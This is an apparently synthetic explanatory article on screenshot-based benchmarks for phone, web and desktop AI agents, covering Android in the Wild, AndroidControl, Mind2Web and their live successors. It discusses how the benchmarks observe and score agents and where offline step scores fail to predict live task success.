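# Screenshot-based benchmarks for phone, web and desktop agents, and what they leave untested

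## How screenshot agents see, act and are scored

A computer-use agent is an AI model, and the software around it, that operates a phone, web browser or desktop computer through its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and fields that people use. Someone gives the agent an instruction in ordinary language, and the agent taps, types and scrolls until it judges the task complete. Researchers measure these agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Tasks range from changing one phone setting to work that may take a person dozens of actions across several programs.

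Before each action, most of these agents receive a screenshot and no sound. That is enough for a great deal of office work and phone use. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, point out that existing benchmarks also consist almost entirely of tasks that an agent can solve from static screenshots.

### The loop

Suppose the instruction is "turn on my 7:00 alarm". The harness (the software that connects the model to the phone) takes a screenshot of the home screen and sends it to the model with the instruction. The model replies with an action, which is to tap the clock icon at a given position. The harness performs the tap, waits a moment while the clock app opens, and sends a second screenshot, which shows a list of alarms with the 7:00 alarm off. The model replies with a tap on that alarm's switch. The harness performs the tap, waits again,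 and sends a third screenshot. The switch is now on, so the model replies that it has finished.

A step is one round of observing, choosing and acting, and an episode is the whole attempt. The observation is what the agent receives before it chooses. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used desktop benchmark, stopped an episode when the agent declared the episode over or reached the limit, which was 15 steps in the first experiments. Limits have grown since, and *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 tasks on Windows, macOS, Ubuntu, iOS, Android and the web, allows 300 steps for most tasks. In both benchmarks, the model also receives its three most recent steps, with their screenshots.

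The commercial products run the same loop but let the model return several actions at once. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide tells developers to run all the returned actions in order and then send back one new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* also lets its model, Claude, return a short batch, such as a click, some typing and a request for a screenshot. Batching saves time, but the screen can change several times within a batch, and the model may see only the final screen.

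The vocabulary of actions is small:

- Tap (a click, on a desktop) presses on one spot or element.
- Type enters text, usually into whichever field the last tap selected.
- Scroll moves the contents of a page or list.
- Drag presses at one point and releases at another, for instance to move a slider.
- Wait does nothing for a moment, so that a slow screen can settle.
- Finish ends the episode, either as "done" or as "this task is impossible".

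In OSWorld, 30 of the 369 tasks are impossible, and an agent gets credit for them only by reporting that they are. Agents also sometimes need to wait, which uses up a step in OS-Omni. Shen and colleagues list acting before a program has loaded and typing into a dialog that has just opened among the typical failures of agents that work from screenshots.

### Four ways to name a target

Grounding means turning an intention, such as "press Save", into the exact element or screen position to act on. Agents do this in four main ways.

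The most general way to specify a click is by raw coordinates, which the model gives as distances from the left and top edges of the screenshot. This works with any program that draws on a screen. It fails when the model picks a point slightly off and hits the 7:30 switch instead of the 7:00 one. It can also fail if the harness shrinks the screenshot to save processing and doesn't convert the model's coordinates back to the full-size screen, which OpenAI warns it must do. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that coordinates can also become outdated, because a dialog may open over the spot after the harness takes the screenshot. Even correct coordinates don't establish what is at that position. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives the example of the word "Send", which a screenshot can show without revealing whether it belongs to a working button.

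In a browser, the agent can instead pick an element of the DOM (document object model), the tree of elements that makes up a web page. The model reads the page's code as text and names an element, such as a button, by its identifier, and the harness finds it wherever it is on the screen. This requires access to the browser's internals, and the code can also be too long for the model. *Beyond Pixels* (Schiepanski and Piël, 2025) collected 52 page snapshots from 18 tasks on real websites, and 42% of the raw snapshots were too long for GPT-4o, which could take in 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at once. The paper's algorithm for merging and trimming elements made every page fit. Trimming doesn't help with a map or drawing program that paints all its controls onto a canvas, because the canvas is a single element however many buttons it shows.

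Phones and desktops have a rough equivalent in the accessibility tree, the structured list of interface elements that an operating system exposes to screen readers for blind users. An entry can give an element's role, name, position and state, so an agent can select the switch named "7:00" and then check that it is on. This seems to help. When Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex agent a tool that checked the tree first and fell back on text recognition and the screenshot, its success rate on a set of Mac tasks rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was about ten points in programs that described their controls well and less than six in those that did not.

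The tree's main weakness is that it holds only what developers put into it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, counted the gaps in AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of recorded phone tasks. Of the elements that needed a written description, mostly because they show no text of their own, 57.27% had one. Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes and switches like the alarm switch, had the lowest rate, at 27.21%, or 30.99% if the hint text inside empty fields counts as a name. The study also found that the recorded tasks lean towards targets that are easier to identify, which probably inflates agents' scores. Among tappable pictures without text on the screens people visited while recording, the ones they touched were 9 percentage points more likely to have descriptions than the others.

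Wang and colleagues mention other faults in trees, such as controls that share a name and list items that may be absent until the program draws them. Xie and colleagues found that the raw trees from their desktop ran to millions of tokens, and they had to filter out most of the content before a model could read the rest.

In the set-of-marks method, the harness draws a numbered label on each element in the screenshot, the model answers with a number, and the harness looks up its position. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (2023) introduced the method and put the labels on regions segmented from the image itself. OSWorld's version takes its boxes from the accessibility tree, so an element missing from the tree gets no number. Labels also cover up a spreadsheet with hundreds of cells, and an action that needs a precise point inside a picture has no element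 to label. Xie and colleagues suggested these as reasons why marks didn't help GPT-4V, which scored 11.77% with them and 12.17% with a plain screenshot plus the tree, though a gap that small could easily be noise. With marks, GPT-4o fell from 11.21% to 4.59%, while Gemini-Pro-1.5 improved from 5.10% to 7.79%, so the value of marks seems to have depended heavily on the model.

### Offline and online benchmarks

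An offline benchmark is built from recordings of a person carrying out each task once, with the screenshot and action saved at every step. Researchers show the agent each saved screenshot and compare its proposed action with the recorded one. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes this procedure, in which the observation is "typically a static screenshot". The usual metric is step accuracy, the share of steps at which the two actions match. The test is easy to run and repeat because no software has to run, but the agent's actions don't affect what it sees next. If it proposes a wrong tap at the second step, the third step still shows the screen that the person reached.

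In an online benchmark, the agent acts in running software, and an evaluator (a program or a model) checks whether it completed the task. If the task is to set an alarm for 7:00, the evaluator might query the phone for an active alarm at that time. The main result is the success rate, the share of tasks the agent fully completes. Some benchmarks add a partial score, the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent reaches, including in tasks it doesn't finish.

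Offline and online tests can disagree. Suppose the recording opens the clock app from the home screen, but an agent gets there by searching for "alarm". The agent succeeds in an online test, but an offline test counts the search as an error. Xie and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a live environment. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical decision that has two valid actions, only one of which is in the recording. An agent that picks the recorded action 20% of the time and the other valid one 70% of the time has an offline score of 0.2 but a 0.9 chance of success. If training it to match the recording changes those figures to 40% and 10%, its offline score doubles to 0.4 while its chance of success drops to 0.5.

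This objection applies mostly to answer keys that accept only one action per step. *OpenCUA* (2025) introduced an offline set of 100 tasks that accepts several actions per step, and found a clear positive correlation between step accuracy on it and success in an online benchmark. However, the agents had only 15 steps in the online test, so they had little chance to notice and undo a mistake, and their first choices mattered a lot. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a ten-step task about 35% of the time. There is less reason to expect the same correlation when agents have hundreds of steps.

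### What one still per step leaves out

Online benchmarks run real software whose screen changes continuously, but the agent gets only one frame per step. Li and Shi put the interval between frames at three to five seconds, which covers the model's thinking, the action and the pause afterwards. A message that appears and fades within that time may never reach the model. The agent also sees only occasional frames of a video and hears no speech. Sending more of the earlier screenshots does not fix this, because each was taken after an action and they do not show what happened in between. When Li and Shi supplied the missing frames and speech on browser tasks that need them, success rates rose by as much as 48 percentage points.

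A benchmark can give agents more than screenshots without running live software, and the reverse is also possible. *OmniGUI* (2026), for example, supplies video clips and sound at every step of its phone tasks, but it is an offline benchmark.

This difficulty is called partial observability, meaning that the agent's observation, *o*, does not contain everything that the right action depends on. The full state of the phone, *s*, includes every setting, every file and whatever is playing through the speaker. Two different states, *s*₁ and *s*₂, can produce the same *o*. If the right action is *a*₁ in the first state and a different action, *a*₂, in the second, an agent that has only *o* must choose each action with the same probability in both. The probabilities of *a*₁ and *a*₂ add up to at most 1, so the agent cannot be reliable in both states. A more capable model has the same limit, because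 *o* does not contain the information needed to tell the states apart.

The alarm instruction could also say, "and if the phone warns you that the alarm volume is off, turn it up". The agent taps the switch. If the volume is off, a warning appears for two seconds and fades before the next screenshot. That screenshot looks the same whether or not the warning appeared, so the agent can't tell from it whether to finish or go to the sound settings.

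Researchers commonly build this condition into their definition of the task. Xie and colleagues treat computer use as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. So does *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), where the observation is just the current screenshot. The usual remedy, which *Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) describes, is to let each choice depend on the whole history of screens and actions:

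$$\pi(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, which gives the probability of each possible action at step *t*. The agent can use its history to recover anything an earlier screenshot showed, such as a price on the previous page. It can also look for missing information. In the alarm example, it could open the sound settings and read the volume, which takes a few extra steps. Neither method recovers information that existed only between two screenshots, or only as sound, and that the software did not store, such as a sentence spoken during a call.

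Hidden state also causes problems in software without sound or motion, because evaluators check the state *s* while the agent relies on the observation *o*. OS-Omni scores the final state of the system, and Shen and colleagues report that agents often make a document look right on screen but don't save it in the form the evaluator expects.

### Why stills remain the default

OS-Omni, which appeared in November 2026, can supply a screenshot, an accessibility tree or both, but Shen and colleagues use only screenshots in their main setting. Every platform can produce a screenshot, which makes it the most uniform basis for comparing one agent on an iPhone and on a Windows desktop. Accessibility trees depend on the platform and the application, and may be incomplete or missing. Agent developers have also been moving towards vision. OS-Omni includes set-of-marks only as an optional side experiment,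 because the labels alter the picture and can draw a model towards regions irrelevant to the task.

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark that spans six platforms, also uses only screenshots, because accessibility trees and page code vary between platforms, contain noise and run long. Xie and colleagues (2024) tried four kinds of input and got the lowest scores from screenshots alone, but still called that configuration the one to aim for in the long run. They seem to have been right. On OS-Omni's Linux tasks, the three strongest models, working from screenshots, all beat the human success rate of 74.6%, although on iOS the best of them scored 33.5 points below people.

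These reasons all favor a picture over a list of elements, but they have no bearing on whether the agent should get one picture or many, or whether it should get sound. An accessibility tree is also a snapshot, so an agent that used trees instead of screenshots, or both, would still miss whatever happened between steps.

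## Android in the Wild: recorded phone sessions scored step by step

Google researchers released one of the largest offline phone benchmarks, *Android in the Wild* (AITW; Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023). It contains 715,142 recorded episodes in which people carried out written instructions on Android phones, along with a rule for scoring an agent's actions against theirs.

### Collecting the sessions

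Paid contractors made the recordings on emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a desktop computer, so they used a mouse and keyboard instead of a touchscreen. They had dedicated buttons for Home, Back and Enter and a separate box for typing. The instructions came from the researchers, Google's help pages for its Pixel phones and a language model. Each episode began on a random screen, so the contractors had to show how to reach the right app. It ended when they marked the task complete or impossible. The researchers asked them to imagine doing the task for a friend, on the friend's phone, and to avoid unnecessary clicks and scrolling.

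The recordings cover Android versions 10 to 13, eight device types from the Pixel 2 XL to the Pixel 6, 159 apps and at least 198 websites. Episodes average 6.5 steps, and about 90% have between 2 and 16. Each step contains a screenshot and an action but no accessibility tree. Software detected the text and icons in each screenshot and stored a box around each one, which the scoring uses.

| Subset | Tasks | Distinct instructions | Episodes | Screens |
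|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GoogleApps | Gmail, Photos, Settings and other Google apps | 306 | 625,542 | 4,903,601 |
| Install | Installing apps and logging in | 688 | 25,760 | 250,058 |
| WebShopping | Shopping on websites | 13,473 | 28,061 | 365,253 |
| General | Questions and miscellaneous app and web tasks | 545 | 9,476 | 85,413 |
| Single | Short actions, mostly on shopping sites | 15,366 | 26,303 | 85,668 |
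| All five | | 30,378 | 715,142 | 5,689,993 |

For the Single subset, contractors watched finished recordings and wrote instructions for short stretches of them, such as "add item to cart".

The dataset is less varied than its size suggests. GoogleApps supplies 87% of the episodes from only 306 instructions, or about 2,000 recordings of each. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (Li, Bishop et al., 2024) counts only about 1,600 distinct instructions across the 505,000 episodes that involve Android apps.

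The often-quoted figure of 715,000 is the number of episodes in Android in the Wild, which together contain almost 5.7 million screens. The comparison table in *OmniGUI* lists 715,000 as the number of steps, which understates the dataset's size about eightfold.

### When two actions count as the same

The scorer compares each action the agent proposes with the person's action at the same step:

- Two taps match if they are no more than 14% of the screen apart. They also match if both fall inside the box of the same detected text or icon, after the scorer enlarges the box to 240% of its size.
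- Two swipes match if both are mainly vertical or both mainly horizontal.
- A tap never matches a swipe. The dividing line is whether the finger moved more than 4% of the screen between touching and lifting.
- Any other action, such as typing, Back, Home or "task complete", matches only an action of the same type.

These rules are loose in places. An adapted copy of Google's scoring code, *action matching*, ignores the text of typing actions, so an agent that types "pizza" gets credit where the person typed "Taylor Swift". A swipe up matches a swipe down because the code compares only the axis. The code measures distance with the screen's height and width each set to 1, so on a phone 2,400 pixels tall, two taps can be 336 pixels apart vertically and still match. Neighboring rows of a settings menu are usually closer together than that, so a tap on the wrong row can pass.

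Let *m*ₜ be 1 if the agent's action at step *t* matches and 0 if it doesn't. For an episode of *n* steps, the two scores are:

$$\text{partial match} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t \qquad\qquad \text{complete match} = \prod_{t=1}^{n} m_t$$

The partial match score is the fraction of actions in an episode that match the recording. The complete match score is 1 only if every action matches. Partial match differs from the partial scores in online benchmarks, which are based on checkpoints.

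The matching rule allows some difference in where a tap lands, but it can fail an agent for reaching the right screen by a different route. Suppose that in a six-step episode the person leaves a page at step four by tapping the arrow at the top left of the app. The agent instead taps the Back button in the phone's navigation bar, at the bottom of the screen, which opens the same previous page. The two taps are about nine-tenths of the screen's height apart and no single element contains both, so they don't match. The dedicated Back action would fail too, because it is a different type of action from a tap. If the other five actions match, the agent gets a partial match of 5/6, or 0.83, and a complete match of 0, even though it made no mistakes. Rawles and colleagues cite these two back buttons as a reason complete matches undercount success.

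### The first scores, and a check against live success

Android in the Wild tested two kinds of agent. The first was trained from scratch to imitate the recordings, which is called behavioral cloning. One version received only the current screen, and another also received the two previous steps. The second agent, Google's language model PaLM 2, received a text description of the screen, either without examples or with five worked examples and a list of its previous actions. The table gives average partial matches in percent.

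| Agent | Standard test | New Android version | New subjects | New verbs | New apps or websites |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation, current screen | 68.7 | 59.2 | 64.2 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Imitation, with history | 73.1 | 63.2 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 59.7 |
| PaLM 2, no examples | 30.9 | 31.6 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 25.3 |
| PaLM 2, five examples | 39.6 | 29.5 | 44.4 | 41.7 | 35.8 |

For the Android version test, the imitation agents were trained on versions 10 to 12 and tested on version 13, and the better agent's score fell by about ten points. "New subjects" and "new verbs" are instructions whose wording follows patterns absent from the training set. Scores fell most on new apps and websites, and by more than the table suggests. The 59.7 is an average over three of the five subsets. The same agent averaged 75.4 on those three in the standard test, so the like-for-like drop is nearly 16 points.

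PaLM 2 was at a disadvantage because it could tap only detected elements, and in a third of the standard test episodes the person tapped somewhere else at least once. Counting only the actions PaLM 2 could take, the version given examples matched 58% of the person's actions. Its scores were measured on 288 episodes per test, so they have a margin of error of about six points either way.

Rawles and colleagues then checked whether the offline score predicts live success. They ran the better imitation agent on GoogleApps tasks, and a person judged about 86 episodes from each of four test sets. The partial match score tended to rise and fall with the live success rate, while the complete match score was lower than that rate. They conclude that the partial match score is a reasonable substitute for live testing, especially for short tasks.

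That is weak support, because it comes from one agent, one subset and four test sets. The judges also failed any episode with an incorrect action, even if the agent could have corrected it later. The check therefore shows that exact matching misses valid alternatives, but it could not show how well step scores predict success for an agent that corrects its own mistakes.

### Replaying a person's history

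Offline scoring cannot test recovery at all, because of what the agent sees after a mistake. Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-S1*, contrast two kinds of history. Writing *o* for a screen and *a* for an action, with a star for those that come from the recording, the agent's history before step *t* is:

$$H_t^{\text{offline}} = (o_1^*, a_1^*, \ldots, o_{t-1}^*, a_{t-1}^*) \qquad\quad H_t^{\text{live}} = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

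Suppose an agent is asked to turn on the 7:00 alarm but opens the timer tab instead of tapping the alarm's switch. On a live phone, the next screenshot shows a timer, and the agent has to notice the mistake and go back. In the offline test, the next screenshot comes from the person's recorded session and shows the 7:00 alarm on. Any action history given to the agent also lists the person's correct tap instead of the agent's wrong one. The agent therefore has no mistake to recover from and can still get the next step right.

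This procedure is called teacher forcing. *D-GARA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a later static benchmark that supplies the "gold-standard screenshot" even after a mistake. *OmniGUI* deliberately keeps the same method to measure how well a model reads each moment, unaffected by earlier errors. That aim is sensible, but it differs from testing whether an agent can finish a task.

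The recordings also contain few mistakes, because the contractors had instructions to avoid unnecessary actions. Training on them therefore gives an agent few examples of the screens that follow a mistake.

Lu and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing agents' step accuracy on AndroidControl, the later collection of recorded phone tasks, with their success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a live phone. The R² was 0.470, meaning that step accuracy accounted for about 47% of the variation in live success. For example, AgentCPM-GUI-8B matched 69.2% of steps and completed 16.4% of the live tasks, while UI-S1-7B, which Lu and colleagues trained, matched 68.2% and completed 34.0%. When the researchers let each agent keep its own earlier outputs as its history and ended the episode at the first mismatch, the R² rose to 0.934.

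Training can also raise step accuracy much more than live success. When Lu and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on the person's history, its step accuracy rose from 52.7% to 59.0%, but its live success rose only from 14.9% to 15.7%. Training on the model's own history instead raised them to 66.8% and 30.4%. These results come from a paper promoting both the training method and the new measure. The new measure still doesn't test recovery, because the episode stops at the first mismatch.

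### From steps to whole tasks

With independent errors and no recovery, an agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For 20 steps at 95% each, that is:

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Li and colleagues, who introduced AndroidControl, calculated that an agent needs to get about 99% of single steps right to complete a five-step task 95% of the time. They had collected 15,283 recorded demonstrations. Extrapolating from how their model improved with more data, they estimated that reaching this level would take 2 million demonstrations for tasks like those in training, and 150 million for unfamiliar tasks and apps.

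Real errors are not independent, so average step accuracy barely constrains the share of whole tasks an agent completes. An agent with 95% step accuracy makes an average of one error per 20-step task. It completes no tasks if it makes exactly one error in each, but 95% of them if all its errors fall in the other 5%.

Errors tend to cluster, because some apps are harder than others. Li and colleagues' best model got 82.5% of steps right in Google's own apps and 58.7% in other companies'. Suppose an agent gets every step right in half of its 20-step tasks and 90% of steps right in the other half. It averages 95% across all steps and completes about 56% of the tasks, compared with 36% if every step had the same 95% chance of being right.

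The paper's own results by task length don't fit the simple formula either, which assumes that errors at each step are independent. The model matched every step in 21.3% of five-step episodes but only 7.6% of six-step ones, with step accuracy between 64% and 71%. At that accuracy, the formula predicts 11% to 18% for five steps and 7% to 13% for six. One extra step should have cut the rate by about a third, but the rate fell by almost two-thirds, probably because the six-step tasks differed in other ways.

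On a live phone, a mistake can lead to an unfamiliar screen, where another mistake is more likely, but an agent can also notice the mistake and go back. A replayed history hides both effects, so live success could be higher or lower than 36%.

### What replaced it

AITW has problems besides its scoring rule. *AMEX* (Chai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists repeated instructions, misaligned element boxes and old versions of apps. Chai and colleagues' agent scored 76.3% on AITW after training on it, but only 56.2% after training on their own collection of phone recordings. On their dataset, it scored 69.3% after training on that dataset and 45.6% after training on AITW. They attribute these gaps partly to changes in the apps' appearance and partly to different habits among the people who made the recordings. Those who recorded AITW tended to search for an app, while those who recorded the newer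 dataset looked for it in the app list. An agent can therefore lose points for opening an app the way the other group did. A smaller dataset, AITZ, kept about 2,500 distinct AITW instructions with one episode each.

The main successor for offline tests is AndroidControl, released in 2024 by a Google group that overlapped with AITW's. It has far fewer episodes than AITW but covers 14,548 distinct tasks in 833 apps. Contractors recorded the episodes on physical phones, and each step includes an accessibility tree and a written description of what the person was about to do. The matching rule is also better, because a tap has to land inside the target element and the Back action counts as equivalent to a tap on the on-screen Back button. Li and colleagues note that offline scoring still gives no credit for alternative routes or corrective actions.

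The answer key has errors too. In *AndroidControl-Curated*, Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025) estimate that about 30% of AndroidControl has unclear tasks, more than one valid action or wrong labels. After their corrections, the score of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, rose from around 60% to 76.5%. Some of that gain probably comes from how they looked for errors. They reviewed only the items that Qwen3-VL-235B and two other agents had all failed. Corrections could therefore raise the model's score but not lower it, because any wrong label it happened to match stayed in place.

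Scores on AndroidControl can also be hard to compare between papers. *ScaleTrack* (2025) reports that earlier work worded the action history in different ways, and that the wording affects the result. *SE-GA* (2026) still tests on the original benchmark, and *Learning with Challenges* (2026) uses the corrected version, where a task counts as a success only if every step is right.

Researchers now mostly use live software to judge whether agents can complete tasks. *AndroidDaily* (Sui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places AITW among the static datasets that "only weakly capture" error recovery and coordination over many steps. Some live tests still use AITW's instructions, though. Lu and colleagues ran AITW tasks live, and their agent completed 74.3% of 300 general tasks and 40.2% of 150 web tasks. A recent "AITW" score may therefore be a live success rate on a few hundred tasks, which is not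 comparable with the 73.1% of steps matched in the 2023 paper.

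## Mind2Web: from saved web pages to live websites

For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, most of them popular in the United States. Android in the Wild, from the same year, is a similar set of recordings for phones. A typical Mind2Web task is to rent a truck at the lowest rate. Tasks take 7.3 actions on average. Other researchers later added screenshots to the recordings and then moved many of the tasks onto live websites.

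### Recording and splitting the tasks

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, proposed the tasks and then demonstrated them. To record a step, a worker clicked an element and chose an operation from a menu, and the recording tool carried it out. The dataset has three operations: click, type and select an option from a list. If a click would affect other people, for instance by booking an appointment, the worker could record it without having the tool perform it.

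The recordings are cleaner than ordinary browsing. Before recording, workers closed pop-up windows and solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Deng and colleagues then deleted leftover steps such as closing an advertisement. They acknowledge that these interruptions are a significant part of the real web, but agents never encounter them in this test.

The original Mind2Web dataset stores a full copy of the page at each step, with enough information to redraw it, but the agent that Deng and colleagues built used only the text of the page's code. The average page has 1,135 elements. Removing the invisible and meaningless ones cut that to 580 but also removed about 5% of the correct targets in the training data.

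The researchers set aside 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three tests of how well an agent generalizes:

- New task (252 tasks): the agent has trained on the same websites, but not on these tasks.
- New website (177 tasks): the websites are unfamiliar, but the agent has trained on others in the same field, such as travel or shopping.
- New domain (912 tasks): the training data contains nothing from two whole fields, information and services.

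The paper reports 73 websites each for the training set and the new-domain test. That can't be right, because the two share no websites and the dataset has only 137 in total. A later version of the dataset lists 53 for the new-domain test.

### Four scores

As in Android in the Wild, the agent receives the person's earlier actions at every step, whatever it proposed itself. Deng and colleagues report four scores:

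- Element accuracy is the share of steps at which the agent picks the right element. If a button contains a text label, either one counts.
- Operation F1 measures how far the words of the agent's operation overlap with the recorded ones.
- Step success rate is the share of steps with both the right element and the right operation.
- Success rate is the share of tasks in which every step is right.

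The F1 score combines precision *P*, the share of the agent's words that appear in the recorded operation, with recall *R*, the share of the recorded words that the agent produced:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the recorded operation is "type New York" and the agent proposes "type New York City". Three of the agent's four words are right and no recorded word is missing, so *P* is 0.75, *R* is 1 and the F1 is 0.86. The step still fails because the operation does not match the recorded one exactly. This is stricter than Android in the Wild, where any typing action matches any other.

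The scoring can still reject a correct click. *ScribeAgent* (2024), which tested an agent trained on recordings of business software, reports that some elements the agent chose were marked wrong because they sat deeper in the page's code than the target, though they did the same thing. The agent also clicked text fields before typing in them, as people do, while the expected action in Mind2Web was to type immediately. Both complaints come from developers arguing that their own agent deserved a higher score, but they are plausible because the test accepts only one recorded action per step.

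### MindAct: rank the elements, then choose

In 2023, processing most of these pages whole was either impossible for language models or very expensive. MindAct, the agent Deng and colleagues built, therefore splits each step between two models.

A small language model with 86 million parameters ranks the elements. It receives the task, the previous actions and a description of one element, which includes the element's text, its main attributes and the elements directly above and below it in the DOM. It then scores how well that element fits the next step. MindAct repeats this for every element on the page and keeps the 50 highest-scoring ones.

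A larger model then chooses among the 50 by answering multiple-choice questions, each showing five elements with the surrounding page code and a "none of these" option. The elements it picks go into new groups for another round, until only one is left or the model has rejected them all. The model also writes the operation, including any text to type. On new tasks, multiple choice gave a step success rate of 41.0%, compared with 17.5% when a model of the same size had to write out the target element itself.

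The best version used the largest Flan-T5, an open model from Google, after training on the 1,009 tasks. Its results, in percent, were:

| Measure | New task | New website | New domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right element among the 50 | 88.9 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| Element accuracy | 55.1 | 42.0 | 42.1 |
| Operation F1 | 75.7 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| Step success rate | 52.0 | 38.9 | 39.6 |
| Success rate | 5.2 | 5.1 | 2.9 |

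Most of the errors came from choosing among the 50 candidate elements. When the right element was among them, the larger model picked it roughly 62% of the time on familiar websites and 49% on unfamiliar ones. Scores on new websites and new domains are almost the same, which Deng and colleagues take as a sign that the difficulty lies in how individual sites work, not in their subject matter. Few tasks were completed correctly from start to finish.

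GPT-4, with three worked examples and no training on the dataset, got between 26% and 36% of steps right on 50 tasks from each test. GPT-3.5 did far worse, partly because it kept answering "none of these", saying that the task could not be finished on the current page. Most tasks do need several pages, but the model only had to choose the next click.

### SeeAct: a good plan and a bad click

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) added screenshots to Mind2Web in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, matching each saved page with its screenshot and releasing the result as Multimodal-Mind2Web. This version keeps all the training tasks but only 1,013 of the 1,341 test tasks, so scores on the two versions come from somewhat different tests. The OmniGUI paper describes Multimodal-Mind2Web as adding audio transcriptions, which appears to be a mistake, since Zheng and colleagues describe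 page code and screenshots but mention no audio.

They added pictures partly because an image can take far fewer tokens than code. One page in their paper takes 186,490 tokens as code and 1,445 as an image. Images also show things the code leaves out, such as what is in a photograph.

Zheng and colleagues' agent, SeeAct, separates planning from grounding. In the planning step, OpenAI's GPT-4V takes the screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as "click the 'Find Your Truck' button". In the grounding step, the agent finds that button in the page. The researchers tried three grounding methods, and also had people identify the element described. People make almost no grounding errors, so their results, in the last row of the table, show roughly how good the plans were. The figures are step success rates in percent, on 30 tasks from each test.

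| How the plan became a click | New task | New website | New domain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model describes the element, software searches the DOM | 16.1 | 12.1 | 19.0 |
| Model picks a label drawn on the screenshot | 20.3 | 13.9 | 23.7 |
| Model picks from a list of elements in code | 39.1 | 32.7 | 42.0 |
| A person finds the element | 61.9 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

The best automatic method, MindAct's multiple choice, scored 20 to 32 points lower than a person carrying out the same plans. Text-only GPT-4 scored 32.3%, 27.0% and 29.7% on the three tests, so the screenshot helped, but less than perfect grounding would have.

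The drawn labels, a form of set-of-marks, did badly because GPT-4V could plan the right step and still give the wrong label. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 such steps. In 54% of them, the target had no label and the model made one up. In the rest, the model found the target but gave the label of another element. These numbers come from a 2023 model and are out of date, but they established grounding as a problem separate from planning.

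### The same tasks on live websites

Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 of the tasks on live websites, after updating dates and replacing tasks that no longer worked. A person watched each run, stopped the agent from doing anything harmful, such as placing an order, and judged whether it had completed the task. The table compares the percentage of whole tasks completed.

| Agent | Saved pages, no wrong step | Saved pages, up to one wrong step | Live |
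|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flan-T5, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4 | 24.4 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1 | 12.2 | 13.3 |
| SeeAct, picking from a list | 3.3 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| SeeAct, with a person finding elements | 13.3 | 27.8 | 51.1 |

SeeAct completed 3 of the 90 tasks by the offline rule and 34 on the live web. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to valid routes that the recordings don't contain. GPT-4V also showed some ability to correct mistakes. In one example, it detected a phone number in the wrong format and generated a plan to fix it.

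The offline score is misleading even when one error is allowed. By that measure, the trained Flan-T5 model did twice as well as SeeAct, but SeeAct did four times as well on live websites. Flan-T5 was trained on recordings made in the same way as the test, so it probably matched the recorded people's actions more closely without being better at the tasks. With 90 tasks, small differences in the live column mean little (GPT-4 beat Flan-T5 by four tasks), but SeeAct's lead is much too large to be chance.

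### Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, live testing was common. OpenAI's Operator and the open-source agent Browser Use had reported scores near 90% on WebVoyager, an older live test that covers 15 websites. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that web agents were that capable and built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, which they presented in *An Illusion of Progress?*

Xue and colleagues first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recordings. Their new benchmark has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Of these, 167 come unchanged from Mind2Web, 24 are rewritten versions, 34 come from an earlier live adaptation, and 75 are new. The tasks are sorted by the number of steps a person needed, with 83 easy (up to five steps), 143 medium (six to ten), and 74 hard (eleven or more).

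Six agents attempted all 300 tasks. At least two people graded every attempt, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Success rate, graded by people (%) |
|---|---:|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3 |
| SeeAct | 30.7 |
| Browser Use | 30.0 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0 |
| Agent-E | 28.0 |

Browser Use scored about 60 points lower than on WebVoyager, and Operator almost 30 points lower. Xue and colleagues stress that several newer agents did worse than SeeAct, which dates from early 2024. With 300 tasks, though, a score near 30% has a margin of error of about five points, so the bottom four agents, including SeeAct, are effectively tied. Even so, the newer agents in that group show no clear improvement over SeeAct after a year of work.

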